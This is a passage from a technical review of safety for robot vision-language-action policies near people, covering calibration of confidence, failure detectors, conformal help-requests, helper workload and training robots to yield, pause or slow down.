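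Another option is to correct the policy's movements from outside, which doesn't depend on how well the policy interprets the scene. Cui and colleagues tested this on a real arm controlled by π0, using a control barrier function (CBF) filter to adjust each chunk of actions before the robot executed it. Without the filter, the arm knocked over a bottle in its path, and with it, the arm went around the bottle. But this was a single demonstration with a stationary obstacle. The arm could still hit a hand that enters its path after the filter has processed a chunk.

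### Simulated people and a real arm

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulation, where the people follow scripts. HARP-Bench can trigger an interruption when the gripper comes close to an object, but the simulated person doesn't flinch, step back or wait to see what the robot will do. The babies and dogs in Bae and colleagues' kitchens also stayed still. Real people might prevent some of the collisions by moving away, and cause others by changing their minds.

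Simulators can also make the robot's reaction time look shorter than it would be in reality. The chunk durations that Bae and colleagues report include only simulated time, not the time the network needs to compute, during which a real hand would keep moving. Sensor noise, imperfect motors and the effects of a real impact are missing or simplified too.

HARP-Bench's scores also don't measure hesitation directly. A policy that waits correctly for the person to return a bowl and then drops it gets the same zero as one that never waited. The benchmark counts any distance below 10 centimetres as too close, a limit Zhou and colleagues chose themselves. Unlike a protective separation distance, it doesn't change with the robot's speed. Their results can be used to rank policies on the same tasks, but not to estimate how often a policy would miss a stop, or stop needlessly, near real people.

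Zhou and colleagues ran a small test on a real arm, using ACT policies trained on data from the simulator. The arm had to put objects in a bin, with 30 trials per condition. It succeeded 12 times when no person took part. When a person did part of the job, a policy trained without people succeeded 4 times, and one trained with simulated people succeeded 10 times. This difference is encouraging, but with so few trials, chance could account for some of it. When the person interrupted by picking up or holding an object, each policy failed all 30 trials. The researchers couldn't measure the distance between the arm and the person precisely, so the test doesn't show whether either policy moved more safely.

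## Turning a policy's uncertainty into a stop or a question

A policy that carries on when a person interrupts may still show signs of trouble. The probabilities it assigns to its next movement may drop, or its network may enter a state it rarely reached in successful runs. If engineers can turn such signs into a reliable measure of confidence, the robot can stop or ask when its confidence gets too low. Earlier we had a robot ask about the cup when it was between 25% and 75% sure that the person wanted it cleared. That rule doesn't work if the robot is right only half the time when it is 75% sure.

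### What a confidence figure should mean

A robot's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the robot succeeds. For example, the robot should succeed in 80% of the runs where its confidence is 80%. In symbols, *P*(success | confidence = *c*) = *c* for every *c*.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a robot is from this. Engineers sort the runs by stated confidence, split them into groups of equal size, and compare the average confidence in each group with the success rate. The ECE is the average gap. Here is an invented example with 100 runs:

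| Group of 25 runs | Average confidence | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Third | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Most confident | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 0.37, so the ECE is 0.37 ÷ 4, or about 0.09. Most of the error comes from the runs that go badly, where the robot is too confident.

A confidence figure can have a low ECE and still be useless for deciding which runs to stop. This robot succeeds in 70 of the 100 runs, so if it stated 70% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but the figure would be the same for every run. Researchers therefore also measure ranking, usually with AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a lower confidence than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The runs in the table score about 0.77, if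 runs in the same group count as ties.

### Confidence taken from action probabilities

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested the simplest source of confidence, the probabilities that some VLAs already compute when they choose a movement. OpenVLA, for example, splits each movement into seven parts, such as wrist rotation and gripper opening. For each part, it assigns a probability to every possible value and picks the most probable. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the seven chosen values and treated the result as the robot's confidence that it would complete the task.

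This average measures the policy's confidence in its next movement. Training does nothing to make it match the success rate. The hope is that confidence is lower in unfamiliar situations, where the policy is also more likely to fail.

Zollo and Zemel tested four vision-language-action models on simulated household tasks, measuring each model's confidence before the robot moved. They tested 22 combinations of model and task set, with 500 runs each. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. OpenVLA had the worst result, on a set of long tasks. It succeeded in 53% of runs, and its confidence was off by 38 percentage points on average. UniVLA succeeded in 97% of runs on an easier set, yet its confidence was off by 16 points. Nearly all of that error must have been underconfidence, since confidence can't exceed 100%. A stop rule based on UniVLA's raw confidence would cause needless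 stops, whereas overconfidence lets a failing robot carry on.

In all six settings that Zollo and Zemel examined with OpenVLA, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. The late decline is easy to explain. Once the robot has knocked a bottle over, its chance of success is close to zero, but the policy may still assign high confidence to its next movement.

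This suggests letting the arm approach an object and judging its confidence just before contact. Zollo and Zemel sketched such a rule for a robot putting a wine bottle on a rack. The robot would halt if its confidence was among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and its gripper was within a few inches of an object. The rule would have stopped one run before the robot touched a bottle that it later knocked over, but it would also have interrupted a successful grasp in another run. The researchers worked out each stage afterwards from the full length of the run, so a working robot would need another way to estimate its progress.

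One of the two corrections they tried is a prompt ensemble. A language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways, and the VLA computes a confidence for each version. The robot uses the average as its confidence but still executes the movement it chose for the original wording. On one task set, this cut OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053. It barely changed the ECE of the other three models.

The other correction, Platt scaling, fits a curve to past runs with known outcomes:

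*g*(*c*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*αc* − *β*))

With *α* = 10 and *β* = −8.5, for instance, a raw confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.73 and one of 0.75 becomes 0.27. Zollo and Zemel found that the ECE could differ by a factor of two between parts of the movement, so they fitted a separate curve to each part, which in some cases lowered the ECE by almost 20%. Platt scaling doesn't change what the robot does, but it needs recorded outcomes from the tasks the robot will perform.

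### Correcting confidence with outcomes

Many newer VLAs, including π0.5, generate continuous movements and have no such probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how familiar the policy's internal state is. It assigns every moment in the successful demonstrations a random string of +1s and −1s, and trains a small network to reproduce the string from the policy's internal features. The network can learn the string exactly if a situation occurs only once, but if it occurs 100 times with 100 different strings, the best output is their average, in which the +1s and −1s nearly cancel. The expected square of each entry is 1/*n* after *n* occurrences, so it falls from 1 to 0.01. A large output therefore suggests that the situation is rare in successful demonstrations.

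The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp and a bad sign after it. VLAConf then averages the outputs over the run so far and applies Platt scaling, fitted on runs with known outcomes. The table compares VLAConf with three alternatives on π0.5, with results averaged over three sets of simulated tasks.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC for failures |
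|---|---|---|
| The average success rate, stated for every run | 0.017 | 0.500 |
| DeepSVDD, an anomaly detector trained on successes | 0.057 | 0.571 |
| Linear predictor trained on outcomes | 0.056 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.876 |

VLAConf had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) of the four but by far the best ranking. A developer who looked only at ECE would have chosen the constant, which can't distinguish failures from successes because it gives every case the same score.

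VLAConf is also fast. On a version of OpenVLA, it produced a confidence estimate in 65 milliseconds, compared with 713 for a prompt ensemble. A hand moving at one metre a second would travel 71 centimetres in 713 milliseconds, though Zollo and Zemel expect that parallel hardware can remove most of the ensemble's delay.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the figure helps to decide when to hand over control. They took 300 simulated runs and let a stronger policy take over briefly in the 10% that VLAConf rated riskiest. The success rate rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Helping in a random 9% of runs raised it only to 89.7%. However, the researchers picked the riskiest runs after seeing each one in full, which a working robot can't do. Helping in 30% of runs instead of 10% gave a lower success rate, 92.0%.

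On a real arm, VLAConf's ECE averaged 0.10 over 151 runs of three tasks and was worst for folding a towel, at 0.16. These are rough estimates because each task had only about 50 runs. The method also did well in simulation under changed lighting, layouts and camera positions, but only after the researchers had refitted the Platt curve to outcomes from each changed setting, and a robot new to a kitchen has no outcomes from that kitchen to use.

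Another approach is to retrain the policy so that its own probabilities reflect its chance of success. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, took pairs of moments from a successful and a failed run of the same task, at about the same fraction of each run. Training penalises the policy unless its confidence in the successful run, *c*₊, exceeds its confidence in the failed run, *c*₋, by at least 0.2:

*L* = max(0, 0.2 − *c*₊ + *c*₋)²

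If the two confidences are 0.80 and 0.75, the penalty is 0.15², or 0.0225. If they are 0.80 and 0.55, there is no penalty.

OpenVLA's AUROC rose from 0.449, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.733 after training. The three retrained copies completed 58, 54 and 53 of 100 test runs, an average of 55%, compared with 58% before training. With so few runs and copies, the drop could be chance. A simple linear predictor attached to the unchanged policy reached an AUROC of 0.644, and Godwin couldn't establish that CalVLA was better. For a robot near people, the separate predictor looks like the better default, since it can't alter how the robot moves. CalVLA also improves only the ranking. Godwin didn't test calibration, choose an alarm threshold or have the robot respond to an alarm.

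### Detectors that raise an alarm during a run

To decide when to stop, a robot needs a score that rises when a run is going wrong and a threshold at which to act. The score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability. Three recent detectors compute such a score from different inputs.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A network with fixed random weights turns each image's features into numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on successful runs, so the two networks' outputs differ on unfamiliar images. For the second score, the policy generates many action chunks from the same image, and FIPER calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible movements. Simple variance would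 be misleading because it is also large when a policy is working properly and can pass an obstacle on either the left or the right.

FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds using 10 to 50 successful runs per task and no failed runs.

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, did use failures. They trained a small network on the internal features of VLAs during successful and failed runs of several tasks, and had it output a failure score at each step. This adds less than a millisecond. They mainly wanted to know whether the detector would work on tasks it hadn't been trained on. In simulation it did fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks and 0.81 on familiar ones. On a real arm, the AUROC fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on new ones. Gu and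 colleagues suspect it fell because failures in their more varied real tasks had less in common.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) works with π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs each action chunk as a string of tokens. It computes four measures of uncertainty for each token and passes the whole sequence to a small network, which decides whether the robot should execute the chunk or ask for help. For the main version, an expert labelled each step of past runs by whether the robot's movement contributed to the task.

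| Detector and setting | Detection rate | False alarms | Average time of first alarm in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, sensitive threshold | 91% of failed runs | 35% of successful runs | 30% of the time limit |
| FIPER, stricter threshold | 72% of failed runs | 16% of successful runs | 47% of the time limit |
| FIPER, alarm if either score is high | 93% of failed runs | 57% of successful runs | 20% of the time limit |
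| INSIGHT, trained on step labels | 78% of steps that needed help | 5% of steps in successful runs | Between steps 5 and 6 of about 15 |

The FIPER rows show a trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. Römer and colleagues suggest using the either-score version where a failure could endanger people, but it would interrupt more than half of all successful runs.

Both thresholds produce mostly false alarms when failures are uncommon. If a policy fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, FIPER with the sensitive threshold would catch 91 of the failures but also flag 315 of the 900 successes, so only 22% of its alarms would be genuine. With the stricter threshold, 33% would be. A helper who sees that most requests are unnecessary will probably start approving them without looking.

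INSIGHT's results also depend heavily on the labels. When Karli and colleagues trained it only on whether each run succeeded, rather than on labels for each step, it asked for help 0.12 times per successful run instead of 0.71, but it detected only about 19% of the steps that needed help. Labelling every step takes an expert's time and requires judgement, since it is often unclear whether a robot will recover.

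These warnings arrive early enough to save a task but too late to protect a hand. With a 20-second time limit, 30% is six seconds, and the hand at the table needs less than one second to reach the cup. On one VLA in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, but a warning that early probably reflects a difficult starting arrangement. It isn't evidence that SAFE would respond to a hand that arrives midway.

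### Setting the threshold with past cases

Conformal prediction, which the section on motion forecasts used to size the region around a person, can also decide when a robot should ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo on this idea. A language model plans the robot's next step by proposing four options, to which the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each. With 99 past cases and a target error rate of 10%, the threshold comes from four steps:

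1. Collect 99 past situations and label the correct next step in each.
2. For each situation, subtract the probability that the model gave the correct step from 1. The result is a score that is high when the model nearly ruled out the right answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the one ranked (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this 90th smallest score is 0.70.
4. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

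This works if the new situation comes from the same mix as the old ones. Its score is then equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions before, between and after the 99 sorted scores. In 90 of those positions it is no larger than the 90th score, so the correct option stays on the list at least 90% of the time.

Suppose the person at the table says "take that away". The model gives clearing the cup a probability of 0.48 and clearing the spoon 0.34, with the rest spread over the other options. Both exceed 0.30, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the person also points at the cup and the probability of that option rises to 0.85, the robot clears the cup without asking.

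The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, but poor calibration leaves more options on the list, so the robot asks more often. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues scored each past run by the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step, so that the error rate applies to the whole run. They used 400 past cases and tightened the threshold slightly to allow for an unlucky sample. KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

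The proof assumes that the person always picks the right option when it is on the list. It also treats a correct choice as a completed task, so it doesn't cover physical failures such as dropping a cup. A 10% error rate includes cases where the robot confidently does the wrong thing without asking.

Karli and colleagues summarise later systems that extend KnowNo to plans with sub-goals, to checks on whether the robot can physically carry out an option, and to teams of robots. The most useful extension for a robot near people may be the one by Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), which Zollo and Zemel describe. In it, a separate verifier decides whether the robot should act, ask a question in words, or request help with the movement. If the robot has identified the cup as the right object but can't grip it, it needs help with the movement, and asking "the cup or the spoon?" would waste time.

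KnowNo's method doesn't transfer easily to VLAs, because they choose among movements rather than a few sentences, and their errors often build up gradually. Karli and colleagues tried it on π0-FAST, with a threshold meant to miss at most 20% of the moments when the robot needed help. It missed 18%, within that limit, but only about a third of its requests for help were necessary. INSIGHT missed 22%, but 80% of its requests were necessary.

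A guarantee that limits false alarms doesn't also limit missed failures, or the reverse. Which error it limits depends on the past cases used to set the threshold. FIPER and SAFE set their thresholds from successful runs only, so their guarantees cover false alarms but not missed failures. FIPER's best-performing threshold, the sensitive one, doesn't have the false-alarm guarantee either.

### When people change their behaviour

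All of these guarantees require new cases to resemble past ones, but the cases can change as people adapt to a robot that asks questions. Suppose that 80% of the instructions in the past cases were clear and 20% were vague, and that the correct option was missing from the list in 5% of clear cases and 30% of vague ones. The overall error rate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If people in the household learn that the robot will ask when in doubt, and become less precise until half of their instructions are vague, the error rate rises to 17.5% with the same robot and threshold.

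A change of tasks or surroundings has the same effect. When Gu and colleagues set SAFE's thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones, false alarms exceeded the intended rate on three of five benchmarks. FIPER's stricter threshold was supposed to hold false alarms to between 1% and 10%, depending on the setting, but they averaged 16%, presumably because the tests included altered objects and positions. Collecting new cases restores the guarantee, but someone has to label them, and people may adapt again.

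### Confidence about the task and about the person

The confidence figures for VLAs described above estimate whether the robot will complete its task. Suppose an arm clears the cup in 95 of 100 runs and hits the person's hand in 10 of those 95. A stated confidence of 95% is perfectly calibrated, but a rule that stops the arm when its confidence is low would let all ten collisions happen. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, most completed runs broke a safety requirement. Zollo and Zemel warn that a well-calibrated policy may still violate physical safety constraints, and Godwin does not claim that better ranking makes a robot safer.

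Counting collisions as failures, as HARP-Bench does, would help only partly. A detector trained on such outcomes would mix up hitting a hand with dropping a plate, and the robot should respond to these differently. It would be better to train a separate detector on its own label, such as whether the gap to the person fell below the protective separation distance. This may be feasible, since Bae and colleagues could often identify an obstacle from a VLA's internal features. But FIPER, SAFE, INSIGHT, VLAConf and CalVLA were all tested on tasks involving objects but no people, so it is unknown whether a reaching hand would raise any of their scores.

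Thumm and colleagues came closest in 2026 to measuring the person's safety. They estimated the rate of dangerous failures from their motion forecasts, and that rate doesn't depend on the policy's confidence. A robot could use both kinds of figure, asking a question when confidence in the task is low and immediately slowing down, stopping or backing away when the person's safety is in doubt.

### Slow answers and busy helpers

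In the VLAConf experiment, the helper was another policy that took over immediately. A human helper needs time to handle each request, and even a small group of robots can fill that person's hour. Suppose ten robots each make 30 attempts an hour with a policy that fails 10% of the time, and FIPER's sensitive threshold triggers the requests. One helper would get about 122 requests an hour, which would take 61 minutes at 30 seconds each. The stricter threshold would reduce this to about 65 requests and 32 minutes of work, but it would miss 28% of failures instead of 9%.

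A helper who is always busy also creates long delays. If requests arrive at random and take 30 seconds on average, but vary a good deal, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average wait of 30 × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) seconds, where *u* is the fraction of time the helper is busy.

| Share of time the helper is busy | Average wait before the helper starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 80% | 2 minutes |
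| 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes |

The formula assumes that robots get into difficulty independently, but often they don't, because a power cut, a software update or a change of lighting can cause problems across a whole fleet at once. One helper can just about manage 200 robots that each ask for help every two hours, but if all 200 ask at the same moment, the last one waits about 100 minutes.

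This is roughly what happened to Waymo's driverless taxis during the San Francisco power cut, when too many of them requested confirmation at once. Hiring enough helpers for such a day would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Waymo's remedy, sending information about outages to the cars, is cheaper because it resolves the same question for the whole fleet at once. A warehouse could similarly group requests that have a common cause.

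A robot near a person should make itself safe by moving its arm clear of the person's hand before it asks a question, because even a quick reply takes a few seconds. The person at the table can usually answer sooner than someone in a remote office and can see which cup is meant, but the question interrupts what they were doing.

Each request also needs a default action in case no answer comes. A robot arm can leave the cup where it is with little harm. A driverless taxi waiting at a dark junction has no default that harmless, because standing still blocks the cars behind it.

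## Training a policy to wait, yield and slow down

An alarm can stop a policy but doesn't change it, so the arm will start reaching again as soon as the alarm clears. Developers can also train the policy to wait or give way. The most direct method is to train it on recordings of a robot doing so.

### Recordings with a person in every scene

Song and colleagues made the HABIT data set for this purpose. It contains 10,563 episodes (164 hours) of two robot arms sharing a table with a person, with 20 tasks for each of three human roles. A collaborator shares a job with the robot, for example by lifting objects off a shelf so the robot can dust it. A coworker does a separate job in the same space, such as sorting bottles while the robot sorts cans. A supervisor directs the robot, for example by pointing to one of four containers.

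One operator controlled the arms and another played the person. Song and colleagues required each operator to act only after seeing what the other did, and banned any signal that the recordings would miss, because a policy can't learn to respond to a cue that its cameras never captured. Both operators knew the order of the steps, so without the first rule the robot's operator could easily have started the next step from memory, and the recordings would have shown the arm moving for no visible reason. The robot's operator pulled the arms back whenever a collision was close. The person worked at different speeds in different episodes, and in the pointing tasks waited for a random time before pointing.

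The researchers then fine-tuned two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on about 200 episodes per task. One copy of each learned from HABIT and another from recordings of the same task with nobody else present. They tested each copy in 20 trials per task with a person at the table. Four of the six test tasks allowed this comparison, because tasks such as taking a duster from someone can't be recorded without a second person. Training with a person helped both models most in the coworker tasks, where collisions fell sharply. It made little difference when the robot served a doughnut, because the instruction already specified which one, for example the third from the left.

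The table shows how the copies trained on HABIT responded to the person. Times run from the person's cue until the gripper reached its next target.

| Task | Person's role | Successful trials, π0.5 | Response, π0.5 | Response, GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting dishes for a napkin | Collaborator | 19 of 20 | 4.6 s | 7.6 s |
| Dusting a shelf | Collaborator | 9 of 20 | 2.5 s | 4.4 s |
| Sorting waste | Coworker | 13 of 20 | Gave way in 43 of 43 conflicts | 42 of 47 |
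| Packing boxes | Coworker | 17 of 20 | Gave way in 49 of 49 conflicts | 60 of 63 |
| Serving a doughnut | Supervisor | 19 of 20 | 7.1 s | 9.9 s |
| Storing bread | Supervisor | 14 of 20 | 3.0 s | 6.4 s |

A conflict here means the person's arm entered the robot's workspace while the robot was acting. π0.5 gave way in all 92 conflicts, a very good result for a learned policy. But with a sample this small, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a robot that met 100 such conflicts a day would hit someone about three times a day.

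The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of yielding. A policy trained at an empty table may perform badly near a person partly because its training images contained no people. The retreats are better evidence of yielding, because exposure to images of people wouldn't by itself teach a policy to pull its arms back.

Yielding remained fairly reliable when the people changed. π0.5's average success rate over the six tasks fell from 76% to 65% with clothing colours that weren't in the training data, and to 64% with people of unfamiliar build. Most of the additional failures were in handling objects, though the robot also misread more pointing gestures from people of unfamiliar build. When two people took turns at sorting waste, the robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once, which didn't occur in any of the recordings.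 The recordings all come from one site and ten operators, so robots in homes and factories will encounter many more situations that the recordings don't cover.

Training on HABIT also seems to make new shared tasks easier to learn. Song and colleagues first trained π0.5 on 41 other HABIT tasks and then on the waste-sorting task. With 50 demonstrations of the new task, it did as well as a copy that skipped the other HABIT tasks and had 200 demonstrations. On the shelf task, the copy first trained on other HABIT tasks reached 60% with 100 demonstrations, while the one without that training never exceeded 45%. This fits the results in *Learning to Assist*, where π0.5 needed up to 60 demonstrations to learn handovers reliably. In HARP-Bench, adding people to the training data helped much less, but that experiment used simulated people and a policy without large-scale pretraining.

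### Why a pause is harder to teach than a retreat

Song and colleagues had their operators retreat because they found during development that a policy trained on demonstrations of pausing in place often collided with the person, while one trained on demonstrations of pulling back learned to avoid the person. They report this as an observation, without counts, but there are good reasons to expect it.

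One is the training objective. In the earlier behaviour cloning example, a policy that moved one centimetre in the 10 of 1,000 moments when it should have held still had an average squared error of only 0.01. Suppose the demonstrator instead pulls back one centimetre in each of those 10 moments. A policy that still moves forward one centimetre is now two centimetres off each time, so its average squared error is 10 × 2² ÷ 1,000 = 0.04. Ignoring the hand now produces four times as much error, and a faster retreat would increase it further.

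Another is causal confusion, in which a policy learns to rely on something that accompanied the right movement in the recordings but didn't cause it. A two-second pause recorded ten times a second produces 20 moments of stillness, and in 19 of them the arm was already still a moment earlier. A policy with access to its recent motion can therefore predict nearly the whole pause from the rule "if still, stay still". That rule doesn't depend on the hand, so it won't stop a moving arm when a hand appears in front of it. A policy that receives only the arm's current position can pick up a similar shortcut, such as pausing where demonstrators usually paused.

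Learning to retreat offers a policy fewer shortcuts than learning to pause, because the arm passes through the same positions on the way in and out, and the most obvious difference is whether a hand is there. Retreating also moves the arm out of the person's way, so a slightly late retreat may still prevent a collision that a late pause would not.

A policy can also have trouble ending a pause if the cue to move is hard to see. It then learns from, say, 20 nearly identical images, 19 paired with staying still and one with moving a centimetre. If it outputs the most common movement, it never sets off. If it outputs the average, it creeps forward by half a millimetre per step. If it picks at random in proportion to the recordings, it sets off after two seconds on average, whatever the person is doing. *Learning to Assist* recounts that such endless pauses were one reason developers adopted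 action chunks, which can contain both the rest of the pause and the movement after it.

Randomised waits work better when the robot has to wait for a person's cue. In the bread-storing task, the person pointed at once in a fifth of the episodes, and the rest were split equally among waits of 1–5, 5–10, 10–20 and 20–30 seconds. If the waits were spread evenly within each range, the average was about ten seconds, or 100 images in which the arm stayed still. Only the gesture predicted when the arm should move, not the elapsed time or the spoken instruction. According to Song and colleagues, the resulting policy waited stably for up to four minutes, eight times as long as the longest wait in its training data. The episodes took longer to record, averaging 32 seconds, compared with 18 for the robot-only version.

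The same policy couldn't do the job when nobody was there to point. It waited indefinitely for a gesture, even though the instruction specified the container. Song and colleagues fixed this by training a third policy on both sets of recordings, with no additional training steps. On the two tasks they tested, it had the highest success rate both with and without a person. Recordings of a robot working alone therefore help teach it when it doesn't need to wait.

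### Help that comes too early

Action chunks prevent endless pauses but can make a robot act too early. In *Learning to Assist*, a robot arm helped people assemble small objects by fetching tools and parts without being told when. A policy trained on demonstrations of this work sometimes held out a screwdriver before the person had reached for it.

The cause is how chunks line up with images. Suppose a demonstrator holds the screwdriver still for ten seconds, recorded as 100 images, until the person's hand comes out. Each image is paired with the next 16 movements. For the last 15 images before the hand appears, those movements include the start of the handover. These 15 images look just like the other 85, so the policy learns to sometimes start the handover while the person is still busy. The researchers call this action leakage. If the robot executes only the first four movements of each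 chunk, only 3 of the 100 images have this effect. Longer waits in the data reduce the problem but don't remove it.

The remedy works while the robot is running, without retraining. The software finds the places where the arm usually waited in the demonstrations. When the arm is near one of them, the policy generates 16 candidate chunks instead of one, and the software favours those that end close to the waiting point. It then shifts the chosen movements part of the way back towards that point. If no candidate stays near the waiting point, as should happen once the person reaches out, both corrections switch off. These steps raise the computing time per chunk from about 67 to 89 milliseconds.

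The researchers tested this by leaving the arm next to an idle person for five minutes, eight times per setting. The table gives averages per test. Drift is the total distance the gripper moved while it should have been waiting.

| Movements executed per chunk | Premature handovers, uncorrected | Premature handovers, corrected | Drift, uncorrected | Drift, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.04 m | 0.49 m |
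| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.29 m | 0.23 m |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.20 m | 0.24 m |
| 16 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.06 m | 0.07 m |

The drift figures show that a robot can keep moving during a learned pause. Even at the shortest setting, the uncorrected gripper drifted more than a metre in total. The rate of premature help also depends heavily on the task. In a longer radio-assembly task, the uncorrected policy with 12 movements per chunk made seven premature handovers in five minutes, compared with 0.2 in the table. The researchers ran that test only twice.

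The correction can trap the arm. Near the waiting point, the strength of the pull is roughly *s* to the power *p*, where *s* is close to 1 if some candidate chunk stays put and close to 0 if they all leave. If the person has reached out and *s* has fallen to 0.0001, the pull cancels only 1% of the movement with *p* = 0.5. With *p* = 0.05, the value the researchers used, it cancels 63% until the candidates reach beyond the waiting area. As *p* approaches zero, the pull cancels nearly all of the movement even when every candidate leaves, and the arm stays where it is, which is why the researchers warn against setting *p* too low.

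Sixteen people then built the radio with two versions of the robot. One executed four movements per chunk without the correction, and the other executed 12 with the correction. The corrected version finished sooner and needed fewer resets, and 11 people preferred it. But it bumped into participants' outstretched hands about eight times, compared with once for the other version. Nobody was hurt. Seven of the eight bumps happened away from any waiting point, so the researchers attribute them to the longer chunks rather than the correction. The correction did not teach the robot to avoid hands, and by making long chunks usable, it encouraged a setting in which the robot reacts more slowly. For a robot that hands over screwdrivers, the shorter chunks look like the safer choice.

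### Speed as an input

So far the policy has either moved at the demonstrators' pace or waited. Slowing down is often better, but a trained policy normally has no speed setting. *TempoVLA* (Jing, Nie and colleagues, 2026) added one by training a policy on the same demonstrations at several speeds, with the speed stated in the instruction.

The software changes the speed of a recording by regrouping its movements. To slow a recording to 0.75 times its original speed, it adds up three consecutive movements and divides the total into four equal ones. Movements of 1, 1 and 2 centimetres become four movements of 1 centimetre, so the arm covers the same distance in four steps instead of three. To speed a recording up, the software merges movements, but never across a change of direction or the opening or closing of the gripper. The training instruction then begins with a phrase such as "Perform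 the task at 0.75x speed."

This works much better than the safety prompts in the earlier experiments, where telling a VLA to slow down near an obstacle had almost no effect, probably because the training data here give the instruction a precise meaning. In simulation, a policy trained at seven speeds succeeded in 95.0% of runs at half speed and 96.9% at normal speed. A policy trained on a wider range succeeded in 92.8% of runs at half speed but only 75.8% at quarter speed, where each movement was so small that the arm often hovered around the object without grasping it. Below some speed, it is therefore better for the robot to stop or retreat than to slow down further.

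A safety layer could set the speed input from the distance to the nearest person. Nobody in the study tested this, and no people were near the robot, but the separation formula shows how it might work. The table is for an arm that moved at 1 m/s in its demonstrations, and it uses the permitted speeds calculated earlier for someone approaching at 1.6 m/s.

| Gap to the person | Permitted speed | Speed input |
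|---|---|---|
| 1.48 m | 1.00 m/s | 1 |
| 1.20 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.75 |
| 1.00 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.5 |
| 0.80 m | 0.36 m/s | None (stop or retreat) |

The safety controller would still need its own brake. The speed input is relative to the demonstrator's pace, which varied from moment to moment, so an input of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any particular speed in metres per second. On a real arm, an input of 0.75 produced 0.63 times the normal pace on average, and 1.25 produced 1.29 times. The policy also applies a new speed only when it computes a new chunk. But with the speed input, the robot would already be moving slowly when someone came close, so the brake would have less speed to remove.

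Jing and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to choose the robot's speed from a view of the scene every two chunks. The success rate on five real tasks rose from 88% at normal speed to 96%, and the work was done about 1.2 times as fast. Their prompt included the instruction "When unsure, prefer the FASTER option." That is reasonable when a mistake means a dropped object, but near a person the model should prefer the slower option when unsure. GPT-4o rarely chose the top speed despite the instruction, but a designer shouldn't rely on a model being more cautious than its prompt requires.

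### The pressure to start sooner

Much recent work on VLAs is aimed at removing waiting. Park, Jeong and Gong (2026), in *Premover*, observe that a robot usually stands idle until the user has finished speaking. In their simulated household tasks, this waiting took up about 55% of the total time. Their robot starts moving once the user has said enough for it to identify the object and begin the movement.

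Premover adds a small network that estimates, after each new word of an instruction, whether the robot has enough information to start moving. A language model supplied the training labels by marking the earliest sufficient word in each instruction. The robot starts only after the estimate passes a threshold in two successive updates. In simulation, it succeeded in 97.6% of runs, compared with 97.9% for a robot that waited for the whole instruction and 73.1% for one that moved immediately. Premover also cut the average time from 8.17 to 7.49 seconds. On a real arm with spoken instructions, the average over five tasks fell from 60.5 seconds with waiting to 49.7 with Premover. Starting immediately took 65.5 seconds and succeeded less often than waiting.

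The network is a kind of learned hesitation. In a test with GR00T N1.7, it alone raised the success rate from 58.4% to 92.2%, but it covers only uncertainty about the instruction. A person who is still talking may also be pointing, reaching or about to change their mind, and an arm that is already moving has less room to respond. Park and colleagues assume that the task stays fixed once the robot has started, so their method doesn't handle a correction such as "clear the cup, no, leave it". In a shared space, a robot could use the early words to prepare a movement away from the person, then wait until the sentence is complete before making its final approach.

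### Rewards and penalties

Instead of copying demonstrations, a policy can learn through reinforcement learning, in which it tries different movements and training strengthens those that lead to a higher total reward. Like the confidence estimates trained on outcomes, this allows learning from failures as well as successes. According to Jing and colleagues, developers have used reinforcement learning to make VLAs faster and more decisive, but slowing down has received little attention. If the reward favors finishing quickly, even a correct pause lowers it, so some other term in the reward has to make waiting worthwhile.

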